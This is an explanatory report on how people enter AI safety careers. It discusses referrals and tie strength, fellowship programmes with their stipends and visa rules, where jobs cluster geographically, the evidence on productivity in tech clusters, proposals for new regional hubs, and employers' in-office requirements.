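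Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves. Additional mutual contacts made a new connection more useful up to about ten, and less useful after that. Connections between people who rarely messaged each other were also more likely to lead to a job than connections between people who messaged often. In industries that use a lot of software, weak ties led people to apply for more jobs than strong ties did, but that part of the study did not follow applicants long enough to show whether they got the jobs.

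A new contact with dozens of mutual friends may therefore add little for someone already established in Berkeley. The Denver manager could gain more from a slight acquaintance at an AI safety organisation, who would know about vacancies that his friends in the software business never hear of. But that acquaintance may not be able to judge his work. On oDesk, recommendations were more informative when the referrer was closer to the candidate, and the endorsements that AI safety employers value most require a strong tie. The LinkedIn researchers counted job moves and did not measure later job performance.

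### Do these results apply to AI safety?

Referrals are probably more valuable in AI safety than in a supermarket. A store manager can see within days whether a cashier turns up on time, but a research project may run for months before anyone knows whether the idea was good. The less an employer can learn from other sources, the more it gains from hearing from someone who has watched the candidate work. Pallais and Sands cite evidence of this from oDesk, where inexperienced workers benefited from belonging to a known agency, but benefited less once they had ratings from earlier employers. Many newcomers to AI safety have no comparable ratings.

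A bad hire also does more harm in a small team, since one person in a team of five is a fifth of the staff. The slogan experiment suggests another advantage of referrals for small teams, because a referred researcher is likely to work closely with the person who recommended them.

Most of the evidence that referred candidates perform better concerns diligence. A former colleague can probably report accurately whether someone meets deadlines or needs constant supervision, which is much of what the employers MATS interviewed wanted to know. Judging whether someone picks good research questions is harder, because experienced researchers disagree about which questions are good. Referrers may praise a candidate's judgement partly because the candidate agrees with them.

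Several recommendations may also rest on only one person's assessment. If a fellow spends six months with a mentor in Berkeley and the mentor praises the fellow to two friends, an employer who hears good things from all three may think they assessed the candidate independently. This mistake is less likely in a supermarket chain with about 5,000 cashiers, most of whom have never met.

Recommendations in AI safety are probably a better guide to a candidate's reliability than they were in the jobs economists have studied, but relying on them probably leaves out more good people. A large chain's staff live in many towns and know different people, whereas staff at AI safety organisations often know one another and will recommend many of the same candidates.

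### Uniform thinking

Hiring acquaintances may also affect which opinions are common in an organisation. Transformer's article on the field's insularity warned of groupthink. None of the experiments above recorded people's opinions, so the argument rests on the likelihood that people who recommend others of similar age and background also recommend those with similar ideas. In AI safety, those include views on how soon very capable systems will arrive, which dangers matter most, and which research could reduce them.

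Team members who share the same assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a research plan has a serious flaw and three colleagues review it, each with a 30% chance of missing the flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they share the mistaken assumption behind the plan, the chance could be as high as 30%, in which case the second and third reviews add nothing. Most teams will fall between these extremes.

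Agreement also helps a new organisation with five staff, which cannot spend every week debating whether its project is worthwhile. People who accept the same starting points can divide up work and move quickly. The field could still have plenty of disagreement if staff agreed within each organisation but differed between organisations. That depends on organisations recruiting from different circles, and many in AI safety rely on the same one.

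Referrals are only one possible cause of uniform thinking. An open hiring round can have a similar effect if it screens applicants for context on the field. Colleagues who share an office and a social life may also come to agree after they are hired. Advertising more jobs would therefore not be enough to bring in different views.

The danger is greatest among funders, whose staff decide which research to fund. If they share a mistaken assumption, it can affect dozens of organisations at once. When hiring grantmakers, a funder could ask for recommendations from people who know the subject well but disagree with its strategy. The funder would still get evidence about the quality of the candidates' work, and those candidates would be less likely to share the team's blind spots.

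## Can a newcomer earn a trusted reference without living in a hub?

A newcomer can earn a trusted reference without settling in a hub, but usually has to spend two to six months in Berkeley, London or Cambridge on a fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field, and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish one in 2026. The field is small, so many fellows with good references will be competing for the same jobs.

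### How a fellow becomes a known candidate

MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks on a research project. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, they should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when the project gets stuck. By the end, the mentor has seen what the fellow does when an experiment fails and how much help the fellow needs. MATS mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, among others, so a hiring manager may already know the mentor's standards.

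Sometimes the mentor's organisation hires the newcomer. Michael Chen worked with METR during the Astra Fellowship, which the research centre Constellation runs in Berkeley, and joined METR's policy team straight after. Aryan Bhatt, who had a mentor at Redwood Research, now runs a team there and has become an Astra mentor, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. Anthropic has run its own fellowship for more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work there full time.

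Fellows also meet people who aren't supervising them. Constellation's office receives more than 300 visits a week from people in the field, who share meals and seminars with the fellows. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Credentials and contacts together received more mentions than skill. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to be among the 123 who responded.

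Three months may still be too short. Some employers told MATS that projects of this length often don't show whether someone can research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely to assess candidates. These would let an organisation screen four or five times as many people, but the participants would produce less research.

MATS fellows can apply to extend their fellowship by 6 to 12 months if their mentor endorses them, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply. They can do the extension remotely with the mentor's approval. The Nairobi engineer could spend 12 weeks in Berkeley and then up to a year at home in Kenya while the same mentor follows her work. For someone who can travel but cannot move, this is probably the best way to earn a strong reference.

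She would first have to get into a programme, which may require a reference. MATS asks applicants to name two referees. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* also requires two, and encourages applicants to include someone from Constellation's network. The engineer knows nobody there. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also take fewer people than they have room for. It suggests that programmes may lose promising people more or less by chance, because reviewers have so little time for each application.

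### Where the main programmes are and whom they admit

Most of the best-known programmes expect fellows to attend in person. At LASR Labs in London, fellows work in teams of three or four to write a paper. The Pivotal Research Fellowship, also in London, is shorter and gives each fellow an outside mentor (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge for researchers and entrepreneurs.

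GovAI's fellowships prepare people for governance work. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a selection process that applicants can complete from home, and After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)* lists the pay and visa terms. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* and AI Safety Camp offer part-time research projects online.

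The table gives winter 2027 terms where organisers have announced them. Pivotal's dates and stipend are from summer 2026, Anthropic's terms are from its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, and the two online programmes' terms are from early 2026.

| Programme | Place and length | Stipend | Remote option | Visa or work permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing and travel | Case by case, depending mainly on the mentor | J-1 visa for Berkeley; no visa support for London |
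| Constellation: Astra | Berkeley, September to February; London office for fellows based in the UK | $8,400 a month | In rare cases | J-1 visa, or work permission linked to an F-1 student visa |
| LASR Labs | London, 13 weeks | £15,000, plus flights | None advertised | Support for a Government Authorised Exchange visa |
| Pivotal | London, 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus travel and help with housing | In exceptional circumstances | Entry as a visitor, according to 2024 guidance |
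| ERA | Cambridge, 10 weeks | £10,000, plus travel | None advertised | Visa support, type unspecified |
| GovAI | London, 3 months | £12,000, plus travel support | In person, with some exceptions for senior candidates | Sponsored three-month UK work visa |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Berkeley or London, 4 months | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | Yes, within the US, UK or Canada | Fellows must already have the right to work; no sponsorship |
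| SPAR | Online, 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | None advertised | Fully remote | No travel required |
| AI Safety Camp | Online, 3 months, about 10 hours a week | $1,000 for team members, if funds allow | Fully remote | No travel required |

The Anthropic programme has the strictest immigration rule on the list. Anthropic sponsors visas for its permanent staff, but told applicants for its 2026 fellowships that it could not sponsor fellows. The engineer could therefore take a full-time job at the company, if it offered her one and obtained the visa, but could not join the programme that would let its researchers get to know her.

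The same programme is one of the most accessible for an engineer in Denver who is a US citizen. Anthropic accepts remote fellows anywhere in the United States, so the engineer could work full time with an Anthropic mentor for four months without moving. The Denver operations manager has the right to work but probably lacks the fluency in Python and strong technical background that fellows must have.

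### Why a programme can admit someone an employer cannot hire

Pivotal's *Entry & Visa Information* (2024) advises fellows to enter the UK as Standard Visitors, under a provision for academic visits, for up to six months. Citizens of some countries can do this without a visa, but others, such as Kenyans, have to apply for one. Border officials may ask for evidence that visitors will do a permitted activity, can support themselves and will leave at the end. Pivotal supplies a letter of invitation with details of the stipend, and expects a return ticket will usually be enough to show that the fellow plans to leave.

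Universities use the same route for short research visits. Imperial College London's *Global Early Career Short Research Fellowship* offered researchers from low- and middle-income countries £950 a week to spend four to eight weeks there in 2026, and paid for their visitor visas.

A visitor cannot go on to take an ordinary job. Pivotal's fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where researchers from Apollo Research also work. The engineer could spend nine weeks there as a visitor and impress people at Apollo, but Apollo would need to get permission for her to work before employing her in London. Her mentor could still recommend her to employers that sponsor visas or hire people in Kenya.

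The time limit can also cut a fellowship short. Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months of funding and mentorship after the original nine weeks. With the full extension, the fellowship lasts longer than a visitor may stay, so a fellow without another visa could not do all of it in London.

Other programmes use visas meant for exchanges or temporary work. MATS used to help fellows enter the United States on B-1 business visitor visas or visa waivers, and the UK as visitors. It now provides J-1 visas, which cover approved exchange programmes in the United States, including research and training. Fellows on J-1 visas have to take part full time. If someone can't get a US visa, MATS expects it can usually place them in its London office, but it doesn't help with British immigration. London is therefore a good alternative for someone whose passport allows easy entry to the UK, but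 a much less certain one for the engineer.

LASR Labs helps its fellows apply under the Government Authorised Exchange route, a British visa for approved schemes of temporary work, training and research. GovAI sponsors a three-month work visa. During part of the processing period, its fellows have to stay in the country where they applied, according to Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*. Final decisions for the fellowship that starts in January 2027 were due in October, which leaves about three months to get the visa.

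These arrangements are easier than permanent employment mainly because they are temporary. A fellowship can therefore make a newcomer known in the field but leave the immigration problem for the next employer.

### Are references from remote programmes worth as much?

Remote programmes reach many people who would struggle to attend in person. SPAR, which the training nonprofit Kairos runs, had 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025. AI Safety Camp deliberately looks beyond the Bay Area and London. Neither programme pays enough to live on. SPAR's 2025 listing *Mentor* described it as a volunteer programme. For its 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp planned to pay team members $1,000 each if it could raise the money, starting with those in low-income countries. But participants can keep their jobs, which a well-paid fellowship in Berkeley rarely allows.

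Employers could give a lot of weight to a reference from one of these programmes if they know the mentor. Kairos lists mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, who presumably judge work by the same standards online as in an office. AI Safety Camp participants work in teams on projects that others proposed, so the value of a reference depends on whether employers know the project's leader.

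Remote mentors usually have less work to judge. A MATS fellow does about 480 hours of research in 12 weeks, while a participant in SPAR, which is remote and part-time, does between 65 and 260 hours in 13 weeks. Contact with mentors may differ less, since even MATS guarantees only an hour a week. Much of the difference in the quality of references could therefore come from the part-time schedule, and a full-time remote fellowship might lead to references nearly as good as those from an in-person one.

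Remote participants miss out on meeting the other people in the building. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, for people who already work full time on AI safety, does not allow remote participation because meeting more than 100 researchers and experts is one of its main benefits. A fellow in Berkeley may leave knowing several people who can describe the fellow's work. SPAR tries to make up for the lack of in-person contact with an online event where participants present their research to employers. The spring 2025 event included a career fair and one-to-one meetings.

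Published placement rates look much higher for in-person programmes. LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. For MATS, the figure is 75% of alumni from before 2026. By contrast, Kairos (2026) found that around 80 of the more than 1,000 people it has trained, or at most about 8%, had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after any of its programmes.

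Location can explain very little of this gap. Kairos set a high bar for which employers counted, and its total includes university group organisers, many of whom are still students. The in-person programmes are also much more selective. Pivotal accepts about 3% of applicants, whereas SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that between 13% and 33% of its applicants got a place in autumn 2025, depending on how many projects they applied for. People who can get into a programme as selective as Pivotal would often have found a job anyway.

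Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* reports 43 jobs and 10 new organisations among the camp's alumni, but not the total number of alumni needed to calculate a rate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests, without data to confirm it, that short or remote programmes probably place a smaller share of people than the 80% often quoted for fellowships.

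MATS could provide better evidence if it published job outcomes separately for in-person and remote fellows. The comparison would be much fairer because both groups otherwise go through the same selection process. It would still be imperfect, since MATS reserves remote places for exceptional candidates or people with particular obligations.

Until someone makes that comparison, a remote programme is most clearly useful as a first step. A SPAR mentor from Redwood could give the Nairobi engineer the kind of reference that Astra encourages applicants to provide. The engineer could then apply to spend a few months in Berkeley with a much better chance of getting in, without having left home to meet her first referee.

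### Conferences and the shortage of programmes for generalists

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 governance fellowships but finds few programmes for generalists such as the Denver manager. The review's author entered fieldbuilding through a special track of the Astra Fellowship, which provided a mentor and six months in the Bay Area. The author could not imagine entering from outside the community without a similar opportunity.

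More programmes for generalists have opened in 2026. Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency, and MATS added a track for founders, fieldbuilders and generalists who want to start new projects. Both are better suited to someone with few family ties than to the manager, who would have to leave his job and spend months away from his children. The MATS track is also a better fit for people who want to start something new than for those who want to run an existing organisation's finances.

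A newcomer could attend a conference, but that alone is unlikely to produce a strong reference, because nobody can learn from a half-hour conversation whether someone can run a payroll or manage a difficult colleague. A conference is mainly useful for finding a person who will give the newcomer some work to do.

A short visit is expensive for the time it gives people from abroad. Five days in London would cost about £680 before flights, at Imperial's rate of £950 a week for food, accommodation and other expenses. The engineer would also need a visitor visa, which officials could refuse. She would have to provide much the same evidence of her finances and plans to return as she would for a nine-week fellowship. People already in a fellowship may get help with these costs. Constellation, for example, gives Astra's strategy and governance fellows $2,000 each for travel to workshops and conferences,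 although they already spend every day among potential referees.

Short residential workshops offer more time with fewer people. Kairos expected to run six between June and November 2026, with about 30 participants each, and plans some workshops for people in mid-career. It considers them the best way it knows to move people who already know about AI safety into full-time work. It bases this view on its own experience and has not published a comparison with other programmes. A workshop would suit the manager's family life. If participants worked on a realistic task together, the organisers might learn enough to recommend him for a trial.

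### Written evaluations that travel with the candidate

Employers often learn a mentor's opinion of a fellow only if they know to ask for it. Some employers MATS interviewed suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor. It would cover the fellow's ability to choose good research questions, speed of work, communication and independence. MATS believes this could greatly reduce employers' uncertainty. MATS already uses a similar format for its own applicants, sending their referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter.

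Standard questions would make it harder for a mentor to hide a weakness behind general praise, and would let employers compare people. An employer learns far more from a mentor who ranks a fellow as the second most independent of the 20 they have supervised than from one who calls the fellow excellent. If the form recorded how many hours the mentor had worked with the fellow, an employer could see how much evidence was behind a remote participant's reference without guessing from the name of the programme.

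A form doesn't help employers who don't know the referee's standards, and they wouldn't know those of the engineer's former boss. They could learn a referee's standards over time by comparing the referee's ratings with how the people hired later performed, but they would need to share the results, and most referees would rate too few people for a reliable comparison.

Mentors may also be less honest when their evaluations are kept on file. They want their fellows to find jobs, and programmes want high placement rates to show funders. If fellows can read the evaluation, a mentor may leave out a criticism they would make by phone. If fellows can't read it, one mentor's mistaken opinion could reach every employer in a small field. Letting fellows decide whether to share the evaluation only partly protects them, because once most fellows share theirs, employers will suspect that anyone who doesn't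 has a bad one.

Kairos is building the Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that could hold such evaluations. Organisations will be able to search it when they recruit, and Kairos is testing it with several fieldbuilding organisations in the United States. Candidates can see everything in their profile, add to it and leave at any time. Kairos doesn't mention mentor evaluations in its announcement, and frank ones would be harder to collect because candidates could read them.

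The database could also help people whom fellowships narrowly reject. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that programmes share the names of strong applicants they had no room for, and let people who came close at one programme skip the first stage of applying to another. A record that the engineer had passed a difficult test and reached the final interview would be weaker than a mentor's reference, but she could earn it from Nairobi without a visa.

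## Where are the jobs, and what does clustering gain and cost?

The San Francisco Bay Area has the most AI safety jobs, followed by London. Vacancy counts show the same order but give different sizes for the Bay Area's lead, because they cover different employers and treat remote jobs differently.

### Counts of jobs by place

The 80,000 Hours job board had 112 AI safety and policy roles in an early tally, probably from 2023. San Francisco had 61 of them (54%), London had 16, and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The number of AI-related roles posted on the board rose from an average of 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024.

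A more recent online list, *Jobs*, gives a location for each vacancy and includes many jobs outside AI. Between 20 February and 6 March 2026 it added 54 openings in AI safety, policy and security, counting fellowships and training programmes but not grants. The Bay Area appeared in 21 (39%), London in eight and Washington in seven, while eight allowed remote work. The remaining 14 were elsewhere, in places such as Montreal, Chicago, Boston, Zurich and Paris. The figures add up to more than 54 because two openings offered more than one of these options.

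Seven of the 21 Bay Area openings were at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, most of them in communications. Because one employer can change a two-week count this much, the fall from 54% to 39% is weak evidence that jobs are moving away from the Bay Area.

The employer directory on the 80,000 Hours job board provides a larger count, with 275 open roles across 26 employers and programmes that work on AI. It lists the regions where each employer hires but not the location of each role, so the table groups roles by their employer's regions.

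| Where the employer hires | Open roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US West Coast only | 94 | 34% |
| UK only | 49 | 18% |
| US East Coast only | 15 | 5% |
| Both US coasts | 39 | 14% |
| UK and one US coast | 17 | 6% |
| Remote, with or without an office | 53 | 19% |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 | 2% |
| No region given | 2 | 1% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 of these roles, more than a third of the total, even though the directory counts only their safety, policy and security jobs. All 39 Anthropic roles are counted under the West Coast, although the company also hires in New York and Washington. The directory gives no number for some important employers, including METR in Berkeley and AISI in London. Some of the government roles concern biosecurity or nuclear weapons rather than AI. Allowing for these gaps, the Bay Area probably has between a third and a half of the field's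 advertised jobs, and London between a seventh and a quarter.

Vacancies are also an imperfect guide to where people work, because a fast-growing employer advertises more jobs than a stable one of the same size. In spring 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) explain that even this is difficult, partly because some people hold positions at several organisations.

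### Why the jobs are in these cities

The Bay Area has the largest share mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI are there. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) attributed 645 of the postings to AI companies, 253 of them to Anthropic. Research nonprofits gain from being near these companies, whose staff they advise, recruit and sometimes criticise. They also gain from being near funders. MIRI, for example, began in Georgia and later moved to the Bay Area, where some of its main supporters lived.

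Commercial AI jobs are also concentrated in a few places. According to Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster*, ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of US generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023, and the Bay Area had nearly a quarter. Brookings attributes this to the need for experienced specialists, the cost of computing and the advantages of an early start.

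University of Maryland researchers had a more hopeful finding for other places. *AI careers spread across the US, outgrowing traditional tech hubs* reports that California's share of US jobs requiring AI skills fell between 2018 and 2023. The two findings are compatible, since a bank in Atlanta may hire people to use AI while the companies that build the most capable models stay where they are. AI safety employers have more reason to be near those companies.

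London has Google DeepMind and AISI. AISI accounted for 215 of the postings Zurek analysed, nearly as many as Anthropic. Because a few employers account for so many of the jobs, one company's plans can noticeably change a city's share. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had seen more safety jobs at Google DeepMind over the previous year and fewer at OpenAI. OpenAI has since advertised for safety staff in London too, in *Data Scientist, Safety*.

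Policy organisations go to Washington to be near lawmakers and federal agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that a former member of Congress founded there, has 34 employees, according to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. One of the seven Washington openings in early 2026 was for a lobbyist to focus on the Senate. Brussels has the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees AI in the European Union, but few of the openings in the early 2026 list were there.

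Some employers need people near both AI companies and governments. Apollo Research, which started in London, was looking for a national security specialist in Washington in early 2026. In August 2024 the European Commission advertised for an AI policy officer in San Francisco. An applicant who can live in only one hub may therefore have more choice than employers' head office locations suggest.

### How shared offices turn neighbours into colleagues

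Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and LISA in London each bring people from many AI safety organisations into one building. Suppose a researcher at a five-person nonprofit works alongside 95 people from other organisations. Over a year of lunches and seminars, dozens of them hear her explain her results and learn what she is good at. If another team in the building gets money for a new post, its manager may think of her before writing an advertisement. A manager who has doubts can easily ask her current colleagues about her in person.

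The office gives her many casual acquaintances, who hear about jobs that her colleagues do not, and a few contacts who have worked with her closely enough to give a convincing reference. Most people outside a hub would have to find these two kinds of contact separately.

Nobody appears to have counted how many hires start through shared offices. Some would have happened anyway, because people with desks there often already have a job or grant in the field, as Constellation's visiting fellows do. Shared offices may therefore help insiders change jobs more than they help newcomers find a first one.

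### Do clusters make people more productive?

Economists have long argued that firms gain from being near others in the same industry. Ideas spread between neighbours, specialist suppliers set up nearby, and workers can change employers without moving. AI safety organisations could benefit in the same ways, but the best-known recent estimate of how much clusters help inventors has serious problems.

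Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors using US patents filed between 1971 and 2007. In computer science, 69% of US inventors were in the field's ten largest clusters, compared with 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. Moretti found that inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their field produced more and better patents.

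Productive inventors may simply be more likely to move to large clusters, which would weaken this evidence for moving AI safety researchers to Berkeley. Local subsidies could also increase both the number of inventors in a city and the number of patents they produce. To rule out such explanations, Moretti used an event study, which compares the years before and after an inventor's move. Moretti also predicted each cluster's size from the number of inventors its firms employed in other cities, so that local subsidies would not affect the result.

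Wiebe (2026), in *Moretti replication published in AER*, found errors in both methods. The event study used the wrong statistical model and did not measure the effect of moving, and the code for the second method failed to sort the data by city. When Wiebe corrected each error, the evidence for an effect disappeared. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original article, accepted Wiebe's criticism in 2026. Inventors in larger clusters still file more patents, but the clusters may not be the reason.

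Wiebe also questioned whether patents from larger clusters are better. Moretti's citation measure gave great weight to whether a patent received any citations at all. With more standard measures, patents from larger clusters received fewer citations. Wiebe suggests that big firms in large clusters may file many patents for use in lawsuits. After another correction, the link between cluster size and the number of patents became much stronger in the largest clusters. This strengthens the case for concentration, though that link may not be causal either.

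Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's work, its main evidence on technology clusters when making housing policy grants. After the corrections, funders have much less reason to assume that moving researchers to a larger cluster will make them more productive, although the corrections do not rule out an effect.

#### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

There is better evidence that people pass on ideas when they meet. In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone location data to study workers at firms that file patents in Silicon Valley. They counted a phone as a worker's if it appeared in a firm's building during at least 20 different hours in a month, which gave about 51,500 workers in the month with the most data. They then estimated how often workers from different firms were in the same place at the same time, and checked whether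 those firms cited each other's patents.

People arrange meetings with those they want to learn from, so a link between meetings and citations could reflect shared interests. The economists therefore looked at the neighbours of each pair of firms. Suppose a chip company is next door to a dentist, and a software company is next door to a law firm. If the dentist's staff often run into the lawyers, the reason is probably a popular café or a shared route to work, which would also bring the chip designers and programmers together. The study used only neighbours in industries that neither cite nor supply each other, and left out meetings within five kilometres of either workplace.

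Atkin and colleagues estimate that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between firms by about 8%. Further tests suggested that the effect came from chance meetings. An earlier study they cite found that being in a different city reduces citations by 3% to 8%. Effects of this size matter, but they don't make good research impossible elsewhere.

The estimate may be too high for other places, because Silicon Valley is known for frequent meetings between people from different firms. Citations also show only that an idea may have travelled, not whether it led to a better invention.

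#### What the findings imply for AI safety

AI safety researchers publish much of their work online, where someone in Nairobi can read it as soon as someone in Berkeley. Distance should therefore be less of a disadvantage than in an industry that keeps its methods secret. Information about the field itself is harder to find. When Zurek began studying its hiring needs, useful insights were often unwritten or in private documents that fieldbuilders shared when they ran into each other at conferences. Some of this could spread further if people wrote it down, and conferences can bring together people who live in different cities.

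The ability to change jobs without moving may matter more in AI safety than in most fields, because many of its nonprofits depend on grants that last a year or two. A researcher whose employer closes in Berkeley can look for work in the same building, but one who moved to a city with a single AI safety employer may have to move again. That makes a hub safer for someone with children at school, once the family has managed to settle there.

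People in the field have proposed a more direct test, which would compare organisations doing similar work in the Bay Area and Britain, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are too few such organisations for a reliable comparison, and they differ in funding, computing power and management. Comparing researchers' work before and after they moved between hubs would be more informative, although the best researchers might be the most likely to move.

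### Housing costs and families

Employers often pay more in a hub. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advertisement for a careers adviser, offers $170,000–205,000 in San Francisco, $150,000–180,000 in Washington, and $130,000–155,000 for remote work elsewhere in the United States. The San Francisco salary is nearly a third higher than the remote one. Some of the difference may reflect competition for staff rather than the cost of living.

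Higher pay helps a single graduate who rents a room much more than it helps a family that needs three bedrooms. If the Denver manager's wife earned $80,000 in Denver and took a year to find a job in California, the household would lose more that year than the extra $40,000 to $50,000 that an adviser earns in San Francisco. Their children would have to change schools, and any grandparents who helped with childcare would stay behind. An employer could pay his moving costs, but that would not solve all of these problems.

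Limits on building keep housing scarce in the Bay Area. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti argued that such limits reduce national growth by keeping workers out of highly productive cities. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* reports that another economist, Brian Greaney, found two coding errors and a serious theoretical flaw in their paper. These problems make the national cost very uncertain, though families still have to pay Bay Area rents.

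Clustering makes the field's shortage of experienced staff harder to solve. People with 15 years of management experience are more likely than recent graduates to have a mortgage, children and a partner with a career. An employer that requires everyone to live in Berkeley therefore loses a larger share of the experienced managers it says are scarce than of the junior applicants it has in large numbers.

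### The case for more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes that the field bring some of the benefits of Berkeley to people who cannot move there. Each new hub would be a shared office for new organisations, independent researchers and people who work remotely for employers elsewhere. Established organisations could open small branches there, and student groups and local events could use the space. Besides Denver, the essay gives Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Atlanta and Montreal as examples of cities without a hub.

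The essay's main argument is about mid-career people, who may be convinced that AI is dangerous but unable to leave their city. A hub in Denver would let the manager meet people in the field after work instead of taking a week's leave to visit Berkeley, but he would still need an employer. Remote researchers who share an office need little management, so his best chance would be a new organisation or a branch large enough to need operations staff.

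The essay also argues that a local office could help someone who has a good idea for a new organisation but, like the manager, can't move. They could find colleagues and advice there, and if the organisation succeeded, it would create jobs for other people in the city. A hub might also help remote workers who find it hard to concentrate at home or who miss discussing their work.

The essay predicts that more hubs would produce more varied ideas. It argues that AI safety communities in Britain and the Bay Area have different priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both. This fits the earlier concern that organisations which recruit from the same circle will make the same mistakes. But a hub in Denver would add few new ideas if its first members had all trained in Berkeley and chose newcomers who agreed with them.

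The essay lists four objections to new hubs. First, people capable of setting up a good hub could be doing other valuable work. Second, a city needs enough interested people to justify an office, yet may struggle to attract them without one. Third, offices cost money, although the essay describes money as a smaller problem for the field than most. Fourth, being together may be so valuable that a new hub does harm by drawing people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington, even if it helps others who could not have moved there.

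Choosing the right city would reduce the second problem. A reader of the essay thought a hub in Boston was long overdue, while Seattle should wait until it had more momentum. The early 2026 vacancies support starting where employers already exist. Boston had an opening for an AI safety researcher, and the research nonprofit LawZero was hiring two people in Montreal. Denver had no vacancies, so a hub there would depend on remote workers or new organisations from the start.

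### Would a new hub add workers or move them?

How much a new hub adds to AI safety work depends on what its members would otherwise have done. Suppose 20 people work at a new hub, and each gets 20% less done than they would in the Bay Area. Without the hub, ten of them would have moved to the Bay Area and ten would have stayed out of AI safety. The ten new people add as much work as eight people in the Bay Area, but the field loses the work of two because the other ten are less productive. The net gain is equal to six full-time people in the Bay Area.

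In this simple model, the hub adds to the field's work if the share of members who would have moved plus the productivity loss is less than 100%. If the loss were close to the 3% to 8% that economists found for citations, a hub could draw most of its members from Berkeley and still add to the field's work. But citations are a poor measure of what people gain from a hub, so the real loss could be larger.

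The model leaves out the cost of the office, what its founders could have done instead, and the effect on people who stay in the Bay Area, who lose some useful colleagues. Also, some members would have worked in the field from home if the hub had not opened, so their gain is only what the office adds to their work. An ordinary shared office might provide that more cheaply.

A hub that mostly attracts recent graduates is likely to compete with Berkeley and London, since many of them could have moved there, while one that recruits established local professionals is more likely to add people to the field. A hub's organisers could test this by asking everyone who takes a desk what they would otherwise be doing, then checking a year later how many of those with no previous job in AI safety had found one.

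## Which organisations want staff in the office, and does the evidence support them?

Someone in a city without a hub could still take an AI safety job if the employer let them work from home. Most of the best-known employers allow this for only part of each week. Research gives them some support, because junior staff who sit near their colleagues get more feedback. The case for five days a week in the office is much weaker, at least for work people can do on a laptop. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI safety researchers who live far from their colleagues do worse work.

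### What employers ask for

Three days a week in the office is a common requirement. OpenAI asks for this in San Francisco for its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job, and the UK's AI Security Institute asks for at least three days in London. For another research job, OpenAI said in August 2026 that staff could work from home on Thursdays and Fridays, but it encouraged people who would prefer a different location to apply because its needs might change.

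Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) may have some choice of city. In March 2026 it offered desks in government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol, along with occasional remote work abroad. By August, one of its advertisements offered the regional offices only "where applicable". Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes its hybrid policy as discretionary, so a candidate in Edinburgh should ask before relying on the office there.

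Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* is a local post in Berkeley. ARC, also in Berkeley, prefers people who can work full time from its office but will discuss remote arrangements in some circumstances. Apollo Research's *Careers at Apollo* describes working in person as the default in London and San Francisco, with a lot of freedom to choose days at home. Earlier, in October 2025, Apollo said it would consider partly remote work only in rare situations. An employer that lets staff choose days at home may therefore still not hire someone in another city.

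In 2022 Google DeepMind's alignment teams required staff to work in London. One team member accepted that the requirement lost a lot of potential talent but valued the productivity that came from working in person. By July 2026 the company described its main safety team as flexible on location, although it expected most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London.

Requirements can also differ between jobs at the same employer. Anthropic usually requires staff to spend at least a quarter of their working time in an office. For its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job, it keeps that minimum but prefers people in the Bay Area. Another job requires at least two days a week in San Francisco. Alignment researchers in London must spend a quarter of their time there and make occasional trips to San Francisco, where most of the team works.

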